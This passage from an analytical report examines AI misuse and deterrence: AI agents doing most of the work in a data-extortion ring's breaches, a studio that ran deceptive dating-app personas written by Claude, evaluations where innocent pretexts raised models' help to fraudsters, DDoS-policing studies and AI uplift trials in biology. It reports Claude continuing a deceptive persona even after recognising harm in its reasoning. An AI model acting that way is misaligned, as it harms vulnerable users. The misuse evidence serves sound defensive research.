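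They searched widely and took whatever they could get. One French-speaking operator automatically checked 1.8 million Android apps for login details that developers had left in them. Affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. The damage spread furthest when the victim supplied software to other companies. One such breach exposed data from about 200 of the supplier's customers, and another from thousands.

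The thefts were fast. At one software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft in hours. At another victim, they used one stolen login token to take full control of the cloud systems in about three hours. The affiliate who had reached the 200 customers also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Operators generally set a broad goal and left the model to examine each system, write and run programs, and keep trying until it succeeded. Anthropic thinks the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

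AI did most of the labour, but its uplift is unclear because nobody knows how many of these companies the same people would have robbed without it. ShinyHunters was already well known. Dissent (2025), in *France issues press statement about arrest of ShinyHunters members*, published a Paris prosecutor's announcement of four arrests in June 2025. AI probably helped the group work faster and reach more victims, though it may have given some affiliates abilities they lacked. Speed alone can defeat a defence, because a security team that takes a day to answer an alarm will arrive after the data has gone.

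Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates and alerted the authorities, other companies and the victims. It does not credit refusals with stopping any of the thefts. Bans were an incomplete defence because the attackers also stole AI access from their victims and used one victim's account for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The group kept operating after Anthropic's bans, though some of the banned affiliates may have given up, since Anthropic does not trace what each of them did next. Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old suspect on 15 September 2026 (Corder, 2026, *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*). *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests* (Krebs, 2026) reports that a teenager in Jordan then took over the ShinyHunters name and boasted of stealing sensitive data from the FBI. The group was extorting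 a former Boeing subsidiary when Jordanian authorities detained the teenager, who is reportedly now helping the FBI identify other members. In October the FBI also arrested a Canadian cybersecurity executive (Muncaster, 2026, *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest*).

### The dating apps

GTG-15001 is an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI personas, and Claude wrote their messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of up to 94 per person.

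Users had a limited number of messages and matches and bought coins to get more. The studio instructed the personas to follow a fixed series of conversational stages, never reveal that they were automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. It also recruited gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which helped convince sceptical users that the apps were genuine. The studio's software generated fake likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

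Charging lonely people by the message does not require AI. ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, spoke to women who had paid for each text, emoji and video on another company's dating sites. The women said that the charming people who wrote to them used the sites for free and kept them paying, with no prospect of romance. Claude let the app studio run without most of the staff such a business would otherwise need.

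### Why refusals failed

A model can refuse only if something in front of it looks wrong. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, whose customers know they are chatting with an artificial partner. App stores offer almost 500 such apps, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*, and one of them, Linky AI, took $700,000 in a month. The same flirtatious message could appear in an honest app or a fraudulent one. The studio's apps were fraudulent because of their advertising, charges and staged video calls, none of which Claude could see from within a conversation.

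The instruction never to disclose automation was a weak clue to the fraud, since companion apps also tell models to stay in character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids it to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. If Claude had always followed that rule, it would have exposed the fraud only to users who asked. Anthropic found that Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the sampled exchanges. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but still carried on. Better training might have prevented those failures, but it would have done little about the far more common exchanges that gave no sign of harm.

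Other companies could see more of the scheme. The table below combines signals Anthropic found with complaints and disputed charges, which app stores and payment firms ordinarily collect.

| Who | Signals they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Thousands of personas under similar instructions; many throwaway customer organisations; traffic from known resellers | Ban the whole cluster; require proof of identity; warn other companies |
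| App store | More than 20 variants of one app; features that change during review; complaints from users | Recheck apps after approval; remove them all and ban the publisher |
| Payment firm | Purchases that bypass the store's own payment system; disputed charges | Hold the studio's earnings; close its merchant account |

The studio had prepared for some of these checks. It varied its apps' code so that the stores would not link them, and it could hide the outside payment route during review. A store would therefore be more likely to catch the fraud if it used an app as an ordinary customer some weeks after approving it. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the details relevant to their stores.

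Anthropic's best signal was the source of the studio's accounts. Most belonged to Chinese reseller networks, which sell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic often catches such accounts through its general checks for abuse, which don't require judging whether a conversation is sincere.

### What tests of fraud assistance measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested how much help a fraudster can get by asking a model. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with police and policy experts on three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. They wrote each for a lone criminal with few technical skills, a lone criminal with technical knowledge, and an organised group. Every test was a conversation of twelve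 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages: planning, researching victims, faking an identity, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and expanding to more victims. One set of prompts stated the criminal purpose, and another requested the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a security presentation.

The team ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models. A language model graded the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 6 on two scales. The team had checked this grader against human experts. *Actionability* measured how ready the material was to use in a crime, and *information access* measured how far the answer improved on a web search.

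Most answers were of little use to a criminal. On actionability, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more, the level at which material is ready to use. On information access, 67.5 per cent scored 1 or 2. Two models that had been trained not to refuse scored 4 or more on actionability 22.5 per cent of the time. An innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. It made the most difference for identity theft, where models refused almost every prompt that stated the real purpose, and less for the other two frauds, where honest and dishonest requests are harder to tell apart.

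The type of criminal had little effect on actionability in Mai and colleagues' statistical analysis. The gap between the most and least helpful models was about 14 times as large as the gap between actor types.

Mai and colleagues tested only text and simple forms of evasion, relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find, and included no models newer than 2025. More importantly, they measured whether a model would give a criminal useful information or materials, but the dating studio already knew how to run its business and needed a cheap writer for millions of ordinary messages. A model could do very well in these tests and still write those messages. AISI recognises the wider problem and, in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, lists agents that could sustain large-scale crime without human supervision among its main concerns.

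### When a scam stops paying

A fraudster who acts rationally continues as long as

*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that a contact leads to a payment, *G* is the gain from a success and *c* is the cost per contact. Suppose, as an invented example, that one contact in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $2,000. The break-even cost is then $0.20 per contact. At a cost of $0.01, a million contacts earn a profit of $190,000. If friction raises the cost to $0.25, the same million contacts lose $50,000 and the business ends, even though every message could still get through.

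Friction that makes fraud unprofitable may not deter or even delay an actor who needs only one success. If a spy service wants one official to reveal a password, and the odds are the same, the friction raises the expected cost of a success, *c*/*p*, from $100 to $2,500, which is still trivial for a state. With a budget of $2,500, the service could make 10,000 attempts at the higher cost per attempt and would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

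*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 people from inside romance-scam compounds, where trafficked or coerced workers each keep up dozens of conversations. Most of the labour went into winning the victim's trust after the first message, and this work was especially easy to automate. AI can therefore make many more scams profitable without teaching anyone how to commit fraud. Graphika reports in *Fauxmantic Overtures* that it found little use of generative AI in romance scams in 2025 but has seen increasing use since.

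Fraudsters can also respond to friction by raising their expected return from each attempt. If better messages raised the success rate to one in 2,000, the break-even cost would be $1, and a cost of $0.25 would no longer deter them. Choosing richer victims would also raise the break-even cost.

### What a ban costs the criminal

A ban raises the cost per contact by making the fraudster buy a new account. If *m* is the cost of running the model for one contact, *F* is the price of a replacement account and *n* is the number of contacts an account handles before the ban, then

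*c* = *m* + *F*/*n*

Suppose that *m* is $0.01 and a new account costs $20. The company has to ban each account within about 105 contacts to push the cost per contact above the $0.20 break-even point. If it takes 5,000 contacts to detect the account, the ban adds less than half a cent to the cost of each. Early detection can therefore matter more than the total number of bans. Banning a cluster of accounts at once may also raise *F*, because the fraudster has to replace the payment cards, email addresses and network connections that linked them.

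The dating apps may have been fairly sensitive to such costs. At a hypothetical price of one cent per message, Claude's 2.36 million messages would have cost $23,600, or about 94 cents per user. If the average user spent a few dollars on coins, that would have easily covered 94 cents, but not a tenfold increase to $9.40.

The extortion ring could absorb much higher AI costs than the dating-app network. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the FBI has linked ShinyHunters to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in payments. That averages roughly $500,000 per breach, including any that earned nothing. An extra few thousand dollars for AI would hardly affect the decision to attack, and an affiliate using a victim's account would not pay even that. The two groups therefore call for different controls, even though they share a motive. To make data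 extortion unprofitable, defenders need to prevent the theft, persuade victims not to pay or arrest the people involved. Backups help when criminals lock a company's files, but not when they threaten to publish them.

### Displacement after the bans

Both groups could keep operating after losing an account. The studio rotated its access to Claude through resellers and throwaway organisations, and it used other companies' models to give the gig workers suggested replies and to make profile pictures. Resellers make bans less disruptive for their customers because they create accounts in bulk and can move a customer from one to another. For example, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which was collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts.

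A fraudster can also switch to another provider or run a downloaded model. DatingNews reports that OpenAI found a network in Cambodia using AI to run a fake dating agency, with a mixture of human and automated messages. In Mai and colleagues' tests, a small, uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the most usable help with fraud when the request had an innocent pretext.

An actor forced to switch models can still end up worse off. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, after safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. The dating studio had less to lose by switching, because it could probably keep its users with slightly duller conversation.

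The bans alone almost certainly did not raise the extortion ring's costs enough to matter. For the dating apps, Anthropic does not report revenue, costs or whether the apps kept running. But the studio's accounts had already handled millions of messages and were easy to replace, so the bans probably caused more inconvenience than loss. Removing the apps from the stores and holding the studio's earnings would hurt it more, because a new app starts without users or reviews. An AI company may help most against this kind of fraud by recognising it early and telling the app stores and payment firms.

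Outsiders could test whether bans work by tracking what resellers charge for access to a model. If bans make access scarcer, prices should rise after a large wave of bans, and the least profitable scams should disappear first.

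## Deterring young offenders: police action against DDoS-for-hire sites

A business gives up a scam when it stops being profitable, but many people who break the law online are teenagers who make little or no money from it. The fear of getting caught may deter them more than the price of a new account. Police forces have spent years trying to create that fear in the DDoS-for-hire market, where, as in AI misuse, a cheap online service supplies the skill that its customers lack.

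Sites that researchers call *booters* sell *distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks*, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and the customer only has to enter a target. Most customers want to knock opponents out of online games, though some pupils have used booters to disrupt online exams. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but many customers think it is legal, partly because booters advertise themselves as tools for testing one's own server. Police have arrested operators, seized sites and warned customers at different times, so researchers can compare the results.

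### What an offender expects to pay

The economist Gary Becker turned the idea of crime as a choice into a formula in 1968. In its simplest version, a person offends if

*G* > *q* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from the crime, *q* is the chance of punishment and *L* is the loss that the punishment would cause, measured in the same units as the gain. In this version, doubling the chance of punishment has exactly the same effect as doubling the punishment. A government could therefore save on police by catching few people and treating them harshly. Durlauf and Nagin analyse this choice with a model in which the government pays separately for catching offenders and for imprisoning them.

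Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Young people in Florida face much heavier penalties from their 18th birthday, yet a careful study of their criminal records found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. California's threat of at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence did reduce arrests among people with two convictions by about 20 per cent, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes. By contrast, when courts made a short jail term almost certain for people who did not pay their fines, many more paid. Tyler (2025) ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity.

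One reason for the difference is that an arrest hurts before any court passes sentence. Family and friends find out, and the offender may lose a job or a place at school. Suppose, as an invented example, that a month of attacks is worth $40 to a teenager after paying the subscription. The chance of arrest is 1 in 1,000. The shame and trouble of an arrest would be as bad as losing $15,000, and the sentence as bad as losing another $10,000. The expected cost is

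0.001 × ($15,000 + $10,000) = $25

so the teenager goes ahead. Doubling the sentence raises the expected cost to $35, which is still too little. Doubling the chance of arrest raises it to $50, and the teenager stops.

Deterrence depends on how likely teenagers think they are to be arrested. Those who think DDoS-for-hire sites are legal see no chance of arrest, so even a life sentence would not deter them. Correcting that belief could therefore do more than longer sentences, even if police made no more arrests.

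### Arrests, sentences and takedowns

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues tested how police action affected attacks on real targets. Their main data came from decoy servers. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured machines to increase its volume. The decoys imitate those machines and record the address of each intended victim without passing on the attack. The team also collected the running attack totals that about 150 booters published on their sites.

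They then fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and seasonal changes, since attacks rise in the school holidays. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction and compared the dates with police actions and court cases.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
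| A British court sentences a man over vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentences an author of Mirai, a DDoS program, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Police and courts were so active in these years that a fall with some other cause could easily coincide with an arrest or a sentence, which weakens the design. The effects of the two court sentences in the table are the most doubtful. Other widely reported sentences had no visible effect. One of these was two years in custody for the operator of a booter called Titaniumstresser, a harsher penalty than the vDOS sentence, which was shorter and suspended. In a follow-up, *Influence, infrastructure, and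 recentering cybercrime policing*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) suspected that the falls after the vDOS and Mirai sentences had other causes, such as large booters that happened to close for a while.

The follow-up also examined 45 arrests made in five police campaigns. Three of the campaigns accounted for 38 of the arrests and led to no significant change in attacks. The other seven arrests came with the seizure of Webstresser or the FBI's seizures in December 2018, so their effect can't be separated from that of the seizures.

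Interviews with nine booter operators, and a search of about 1.8 million chat messages, suggest why arrests had so little effect. Customers assured one another that the FBI was not interested in them or had no power in their country. Operators assumed that anyone who got caught had made a mistake they themselves would avoid. The researchers found no discussion of sentencing in the chat channels, so the sentences probably did not change what users expected to happen to them.

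Takedowns worked better, mostly through deterrence by denial. HackForums closed its booter market after an FBI agent telephoned its owner, which made booters harder to find and left their customers with no common meeting place. The seizures of December 2018 removed two of the three largest booters. Many small booters resell the capacity of a large one, so they failed too. Several people who ran the servers quit, and one told the researchers that such tedious work was no longer worth the risk.

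The seizure of Webstresser had a much shorter effect because its customers soon found other booters. In the weeks after the seizure, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police for leading the operation. Police action can therefore provoke some offenders while it discourages others.

Payment firms also had some success. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. A small inconvenience was often enough to deter casual customers.

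### Warning people before they start

From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show a notice to people in Britain aged 16 to 24 who searched for booter (DDoS-for-hire) sites. The notice carried the agency's name and warned that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British targets grew throughout 2017, although more slowly than attacks on American ones. They stopped growing during the advertising campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Attacks levelled off rather than fell, which suggests that the adverts deterred beginners but had little effect on existing customers, who did not need to search for a booter.

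Collier and colleagues think this happened because the adverts undermined a story that people in the booter world tell themselves, that the attacks are harmless and practically legal. They doubt that fear of punishment explains it. The expected-cost model allows for both explanations, since someone who learns that an act is a crime may feel worse about doing it and also expect more trouble. A former operator told the researchers about quitting after an email from American law enforcement, and thought many young people would treat such a message as a second chance.

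Later campaigns give reason for caution. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns that police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. It compared the change in attacks during each campaign with the change in similar countries that had no adverts. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign but rose by 30 per cent during one of the Dutch ones, and the other five campaigns had no significant overall effect.

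Home visits that NCA officers were making at the same time may have contributed to the British result. Some of the later adverts also appealed to fair play among gamers instead of mentioning the law. The decoys record the location of victims rather than of the attackers the adverts are meant to reach. Records from one booter suggest that only about half of attacks on Dutch targets come from within the Netherlands, which would hide part of any effect. Even so, the evidence for adverts on their own comes largely from one campaign in one country.

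### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Police later combined these methods on a larger scale. In December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and American prosecutors charged six people. The NCA had set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. In May 2023, the police seized 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the first wave.

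In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects of two waves of police action in four sets of attack data. After the first wave, attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent for at most about six weeks. Some of that fall may have been seasonal, because attacks often dip around Christmas. The second wave had no clear effect.

Of the 48 booters targeted in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically within two days. But the revived sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, and total attacks recovered mainly because new, smaller booters opened to meet the remaining demand.

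The first wave probably drove out the least committed operators and customers, leaving a more committed group for the second. A deterrent that works well on casual participants can therefore look useless when police repeat it, even though the people it first deterred may have stayed away. Attitudes also seem to have changed over a longer period. HackForums members had once mocked the abilities of the British police, but now they warned each other about the NCA's fake sites and seldom claimed that booters were legal. Vu and colleagues cannot say how much of this change the police caused.

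Most customers were also easy to identify. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a service that hides the user's IP address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Police could therefore have made a realistic threat to find them.

### Warnings, bans and prosecutions for AI misuse

An AI company can warn users at an even better moment than a search engine can, because its warning can appear within seconds of a user showing an interest. When a model refuses to write a program that steals passwords, the company could use the refusal to tell the user that using such a program is a crime, that the company reviews the accounts of users who keep asking, and that there are legal ways to learn hacking.

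Experiments with warnings in other settings have had mixed results. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite one in which some warning banners halved visits to a barely legal pornography site. Banners shown to intruders on computers they had broken into did not reduce the number of break-ins, though they seemed to shorten them. This fits the booter evidence, since warnings appear to work better on people who have not yet committed themselves.

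Warnings also have drawbacks. A computer security student threatened with police action over an innocent question may stop asking useful ones. Users would learn to ignore frequent warnings that had no consequences. A company could test whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks by randomly giving half of refused users a plain refusal and the other half a warning, then comparing how many in each group try again, including from new accounts.

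Bans can deter as well as obstruct. Suppose the invented teenager wants to use an AI model for some equally enjoyable mischief, with the same chance of arrest. If the company catches half of such users, and losing the account is as bad as losing $40, bans raise the expected cost from $25 to $45. That exceeds the $40 gain, so the teenager stops, even though a ban is a far milder punishment than prison. This only works if the teenager knows about the bans. AI companies describe some of them in long reports for security specialists, which few teenagers will read. A notice inside the product would reach more potential offenders, much as the NCA's adverts did.

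Authorities have begun prosecuting people for cybercrime involving AI, and some of the suspects are teenagers. In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old with no background in computing a suspended three-year sentence for creating malicious software with generative AI. In February 2025, Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program for breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. That December, they arrested a 17-year-old who had allegedly used ChatGPT to help him attack a chain of internet cafés.

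Lawmakers have mostly responded by increasing penalties. Since October 2025, Italian courts have been able to impose a longer sentence when an offender's use of AI made a crime more insidious or harder to defend against, or worsened its consequences. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that its prosecutors would seek longer sentences for crimes that AI made significantly more dangerous. A bill introduced in Congress in November 2025 would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI.

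If Nagin is right, such rules will deter few people unless the chance of getting caught rises too. A well-publicised case in which a chat history led police to a suspect might deter more people than a heavier sentence, though it would also push some people towards downloaded models.

No published study appears to have measured whether these prosecutions or rules have deterred anyone. Outsiders have no way to count AI misuse comparable to the decoy servers, which counted DDoS attacks whether or not a victim complained. AI companies' records of refused requests and banned accounts are a partial substitute. The companies could use them to check whether hacking attempts fell more in Japan after the arrests there than in countries where the news got little attention.

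### Who is harder to deter

Booter customers are unusually easy to discourage. They gain little from an attack, many do not know that it is a crime, and most live where police could visit their parents. Professional criminals differ in all three ways. If a data theft earns a gang $500,000 and a prison term would be as bad as losing $5 million, the threat outweighs the gain only when the chance of punishment exceeds 10 per cent per theft. Gangs also know that they are breaking the law, so they learn nothing new from a warning.

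Punishment is an even weaker deterrent for offenders abroad. The seizure of Webstresser had no significant effect on attacks in Russia, which does not normally extradite its citizens. Indictments and sanctions also seldom affect state hackers personally.

Attackers who expect to die present a different problem, because a prison sentence adds nothing to *L* for them. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) examine this objection to deterrence and two other common ones: that terrorists are irrational and that they have no known address to retaliate against. They accept that threats to life and liberty may not deter the most committed attackers, but deny that this makes terrorist groups impossible to deter.

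Their argument begins with the conditions for deterrence by punishment. The other side must understand the threat and weigh costs against benefits. The state must be able to harm something that the other side values more than what it expects to gain by acting. The state's threats of punishment and promises of restraint must both be believable, because a person who expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back. (An AI company removes that reason if it bans users after their first refused request, whatever they do next.) This kind of deterrence is impossible if the two sides want exactly opposite things.

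Trager and Zagorcheva point out that terrorist groups usually have several goals, some more important than others, and choose methods to suit them. A large attack also takes long preparation and needs people who supply money, shelter or materials. Many of these helpers are less committed than the attacker and have ordinary lives to lose, so a state can deter them early in the process.

A state can also threaten a group's political aims. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political goals and could withdraw those concessions if the Front worked with al-Qaida. They could therefore threaten the Front without having to find its members or frighten them with death.

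This reasoning is less promising against a group that sees killing as many people as possible as an end in itself, because a government has nothing acceptable to offer it. A lone attacker may have no helpers to frighten and no political programme to bargain over. Denial can still work in both cases because such attackers may fear failure, but a sufficiently motivated one may accept very poor odds.

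AI could also weaken the part of Trager and Zagorcheva's argument that depends on helpers. A group that needed a chemist or a programmer once had to recruit someone who might refuse, lose their nerve or talk to the police. If a model can do enough of that person's work, the group no longer needs the member who was easiest to deter.

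## Ideological groups seeking mass casualties: Aum Shinrikyo and biology classifiers

The need to rely on trusted members badly hampered Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to develop biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Aum had millions of dollars, university-trained scientists and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who wanted to hasten the end of the world. The group's attempts to spread disease apparently harmed nobody, but on 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital.

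Danzig, Sageman and colleagues investigated why in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Between 2008 and 2012 they interviewed former members, some of them on death row. The head of the biological programme would not talk to them, and Aum's own scientists never knew exactly what they had made, so parts of the explanation are informed guesses.

### Why the biological programme failed

Aum's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, was unusually skilled. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained as a virologist but tried to make weapons from bacteria, which he knew mostly from theory. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe".

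The chemists also found it easier to get supplies and test their work. Aum could order ordinary chemicals through businesses that had a plausible use for them, but it avoided ordering dangerous bacteria because that might attract attention. The chemists could soon tell whether a batch had worked, but the biologists could not, so when their attacks failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment while others blamed the bacteria.

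Secrecy made these problems harder to solve. Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a company would, so it gave the job to whichever trusted believer seemed closest to qualified. It also could not easily ask an outsider for a second opinion. Endo owed his high rank mostly to his religious standing and fundraising, and that rank kept his programme going through repeated failures. Tsuchiya, a junior member, had little influence. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

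Even the chemical programme only partly succeeded. Aum made sarin in a laboratory, but its planned factory never produced any. Months before the subway attack, the leaders destroyed their purer sarin because they feared discovery. When they later expected a police raid, they hurriedly made an impure batch and released it crudely on the subway. Danzig and colleagues think that a better-prepared attack would have killed many more people.

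Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that if Aum had overcome one obstacle to its biological weapons, another would probably have stopped it. Bleek worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, so this assessment is not entirely independent of it. Neither account treats the failure as a reason to relax, because Aum kept returning to these weapons despite accidents and years of poor results. One of its doctors later said that the group would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years.

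### What AI could have added

Aum had little trouble finding published information, so a model that only supplied facts would mainly have saved it time. Its scientists lacked practical skill, and a model could have helped somewhat with that. A model cannot handle laboratory equipment for a novice, but it can help diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. Asahara could also have used one to learn that his deadlines were impossible, though he could have ignored this, as he could ignore his own staff.

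The greatest benefit of an AI model to Aum might have been secrecy. Danzig and colleagues describe a dilemma that other groups are likely to share. Limiting the work to a few trusted people protects the secret but also limits the skills available. An AI model provides some expertise without involving an outsider who might go to the police, and if the group downloads the model, no company sees the conversation.

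Aum's scientists were somewhere between beginners and experts in what they were attempting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* goes further and argues that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices. But most of the experiments have tested novices.

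### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

The experiments have given very different results depending on whether participants answered questions and did computer tasks or did hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They set problems from eight collections of difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Some participants could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, while others had only the internet. Ten switched between the two conditions from one task to the next. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

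Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, the novices with AI did better than the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

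*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying biology or a related science.

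Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

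Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

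The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group finished. Before seeing the results, experts and skilled forecasters expected 12 per cent to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore provides fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

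It remains the only large laboratory trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two smaller trials from 2025. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. The other, with ten, leaned in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive.

The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, which involved no laboratory work. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Reflection's model, Beam, or a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with a large outlier, especially as the trial compared the two models with each other instead of with an internet search.

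### Why the results differ

Written tests put questions in an expert's vocabulary, but a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and then whether the answer is right. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look or how to work without contaminating them. Participants in both groups of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

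Errors also matter more in a laboratory. Someone who gets nine questions in ten right scores 90 per cent on a test. If a procedure has ten steps and every one must work, the same reliability gives

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

or about one success in three attempts. At 80 per cent reliability, only about one attempt in nine succeeds. AI can therefore improve someone's test score a lot while the full procedure still usually fails.

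Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found another cause for the trial's result, which many people had taken as proof that practical skill was the real barrier. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

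The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent that the original count implied. The 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, repeating the trial today would probably find more uplift.

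Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also think that people rely too much on novices' clumsiness as a safeguard. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In Active Site's trial, most participants learned to keep cells alive, even without AI. Aum's biologists, by contrast, worked for years without finding out why they were failing. A better model could help a similar group most with that kind of diagnosis, which trials with novices hardly test.

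### What biology classifiers block

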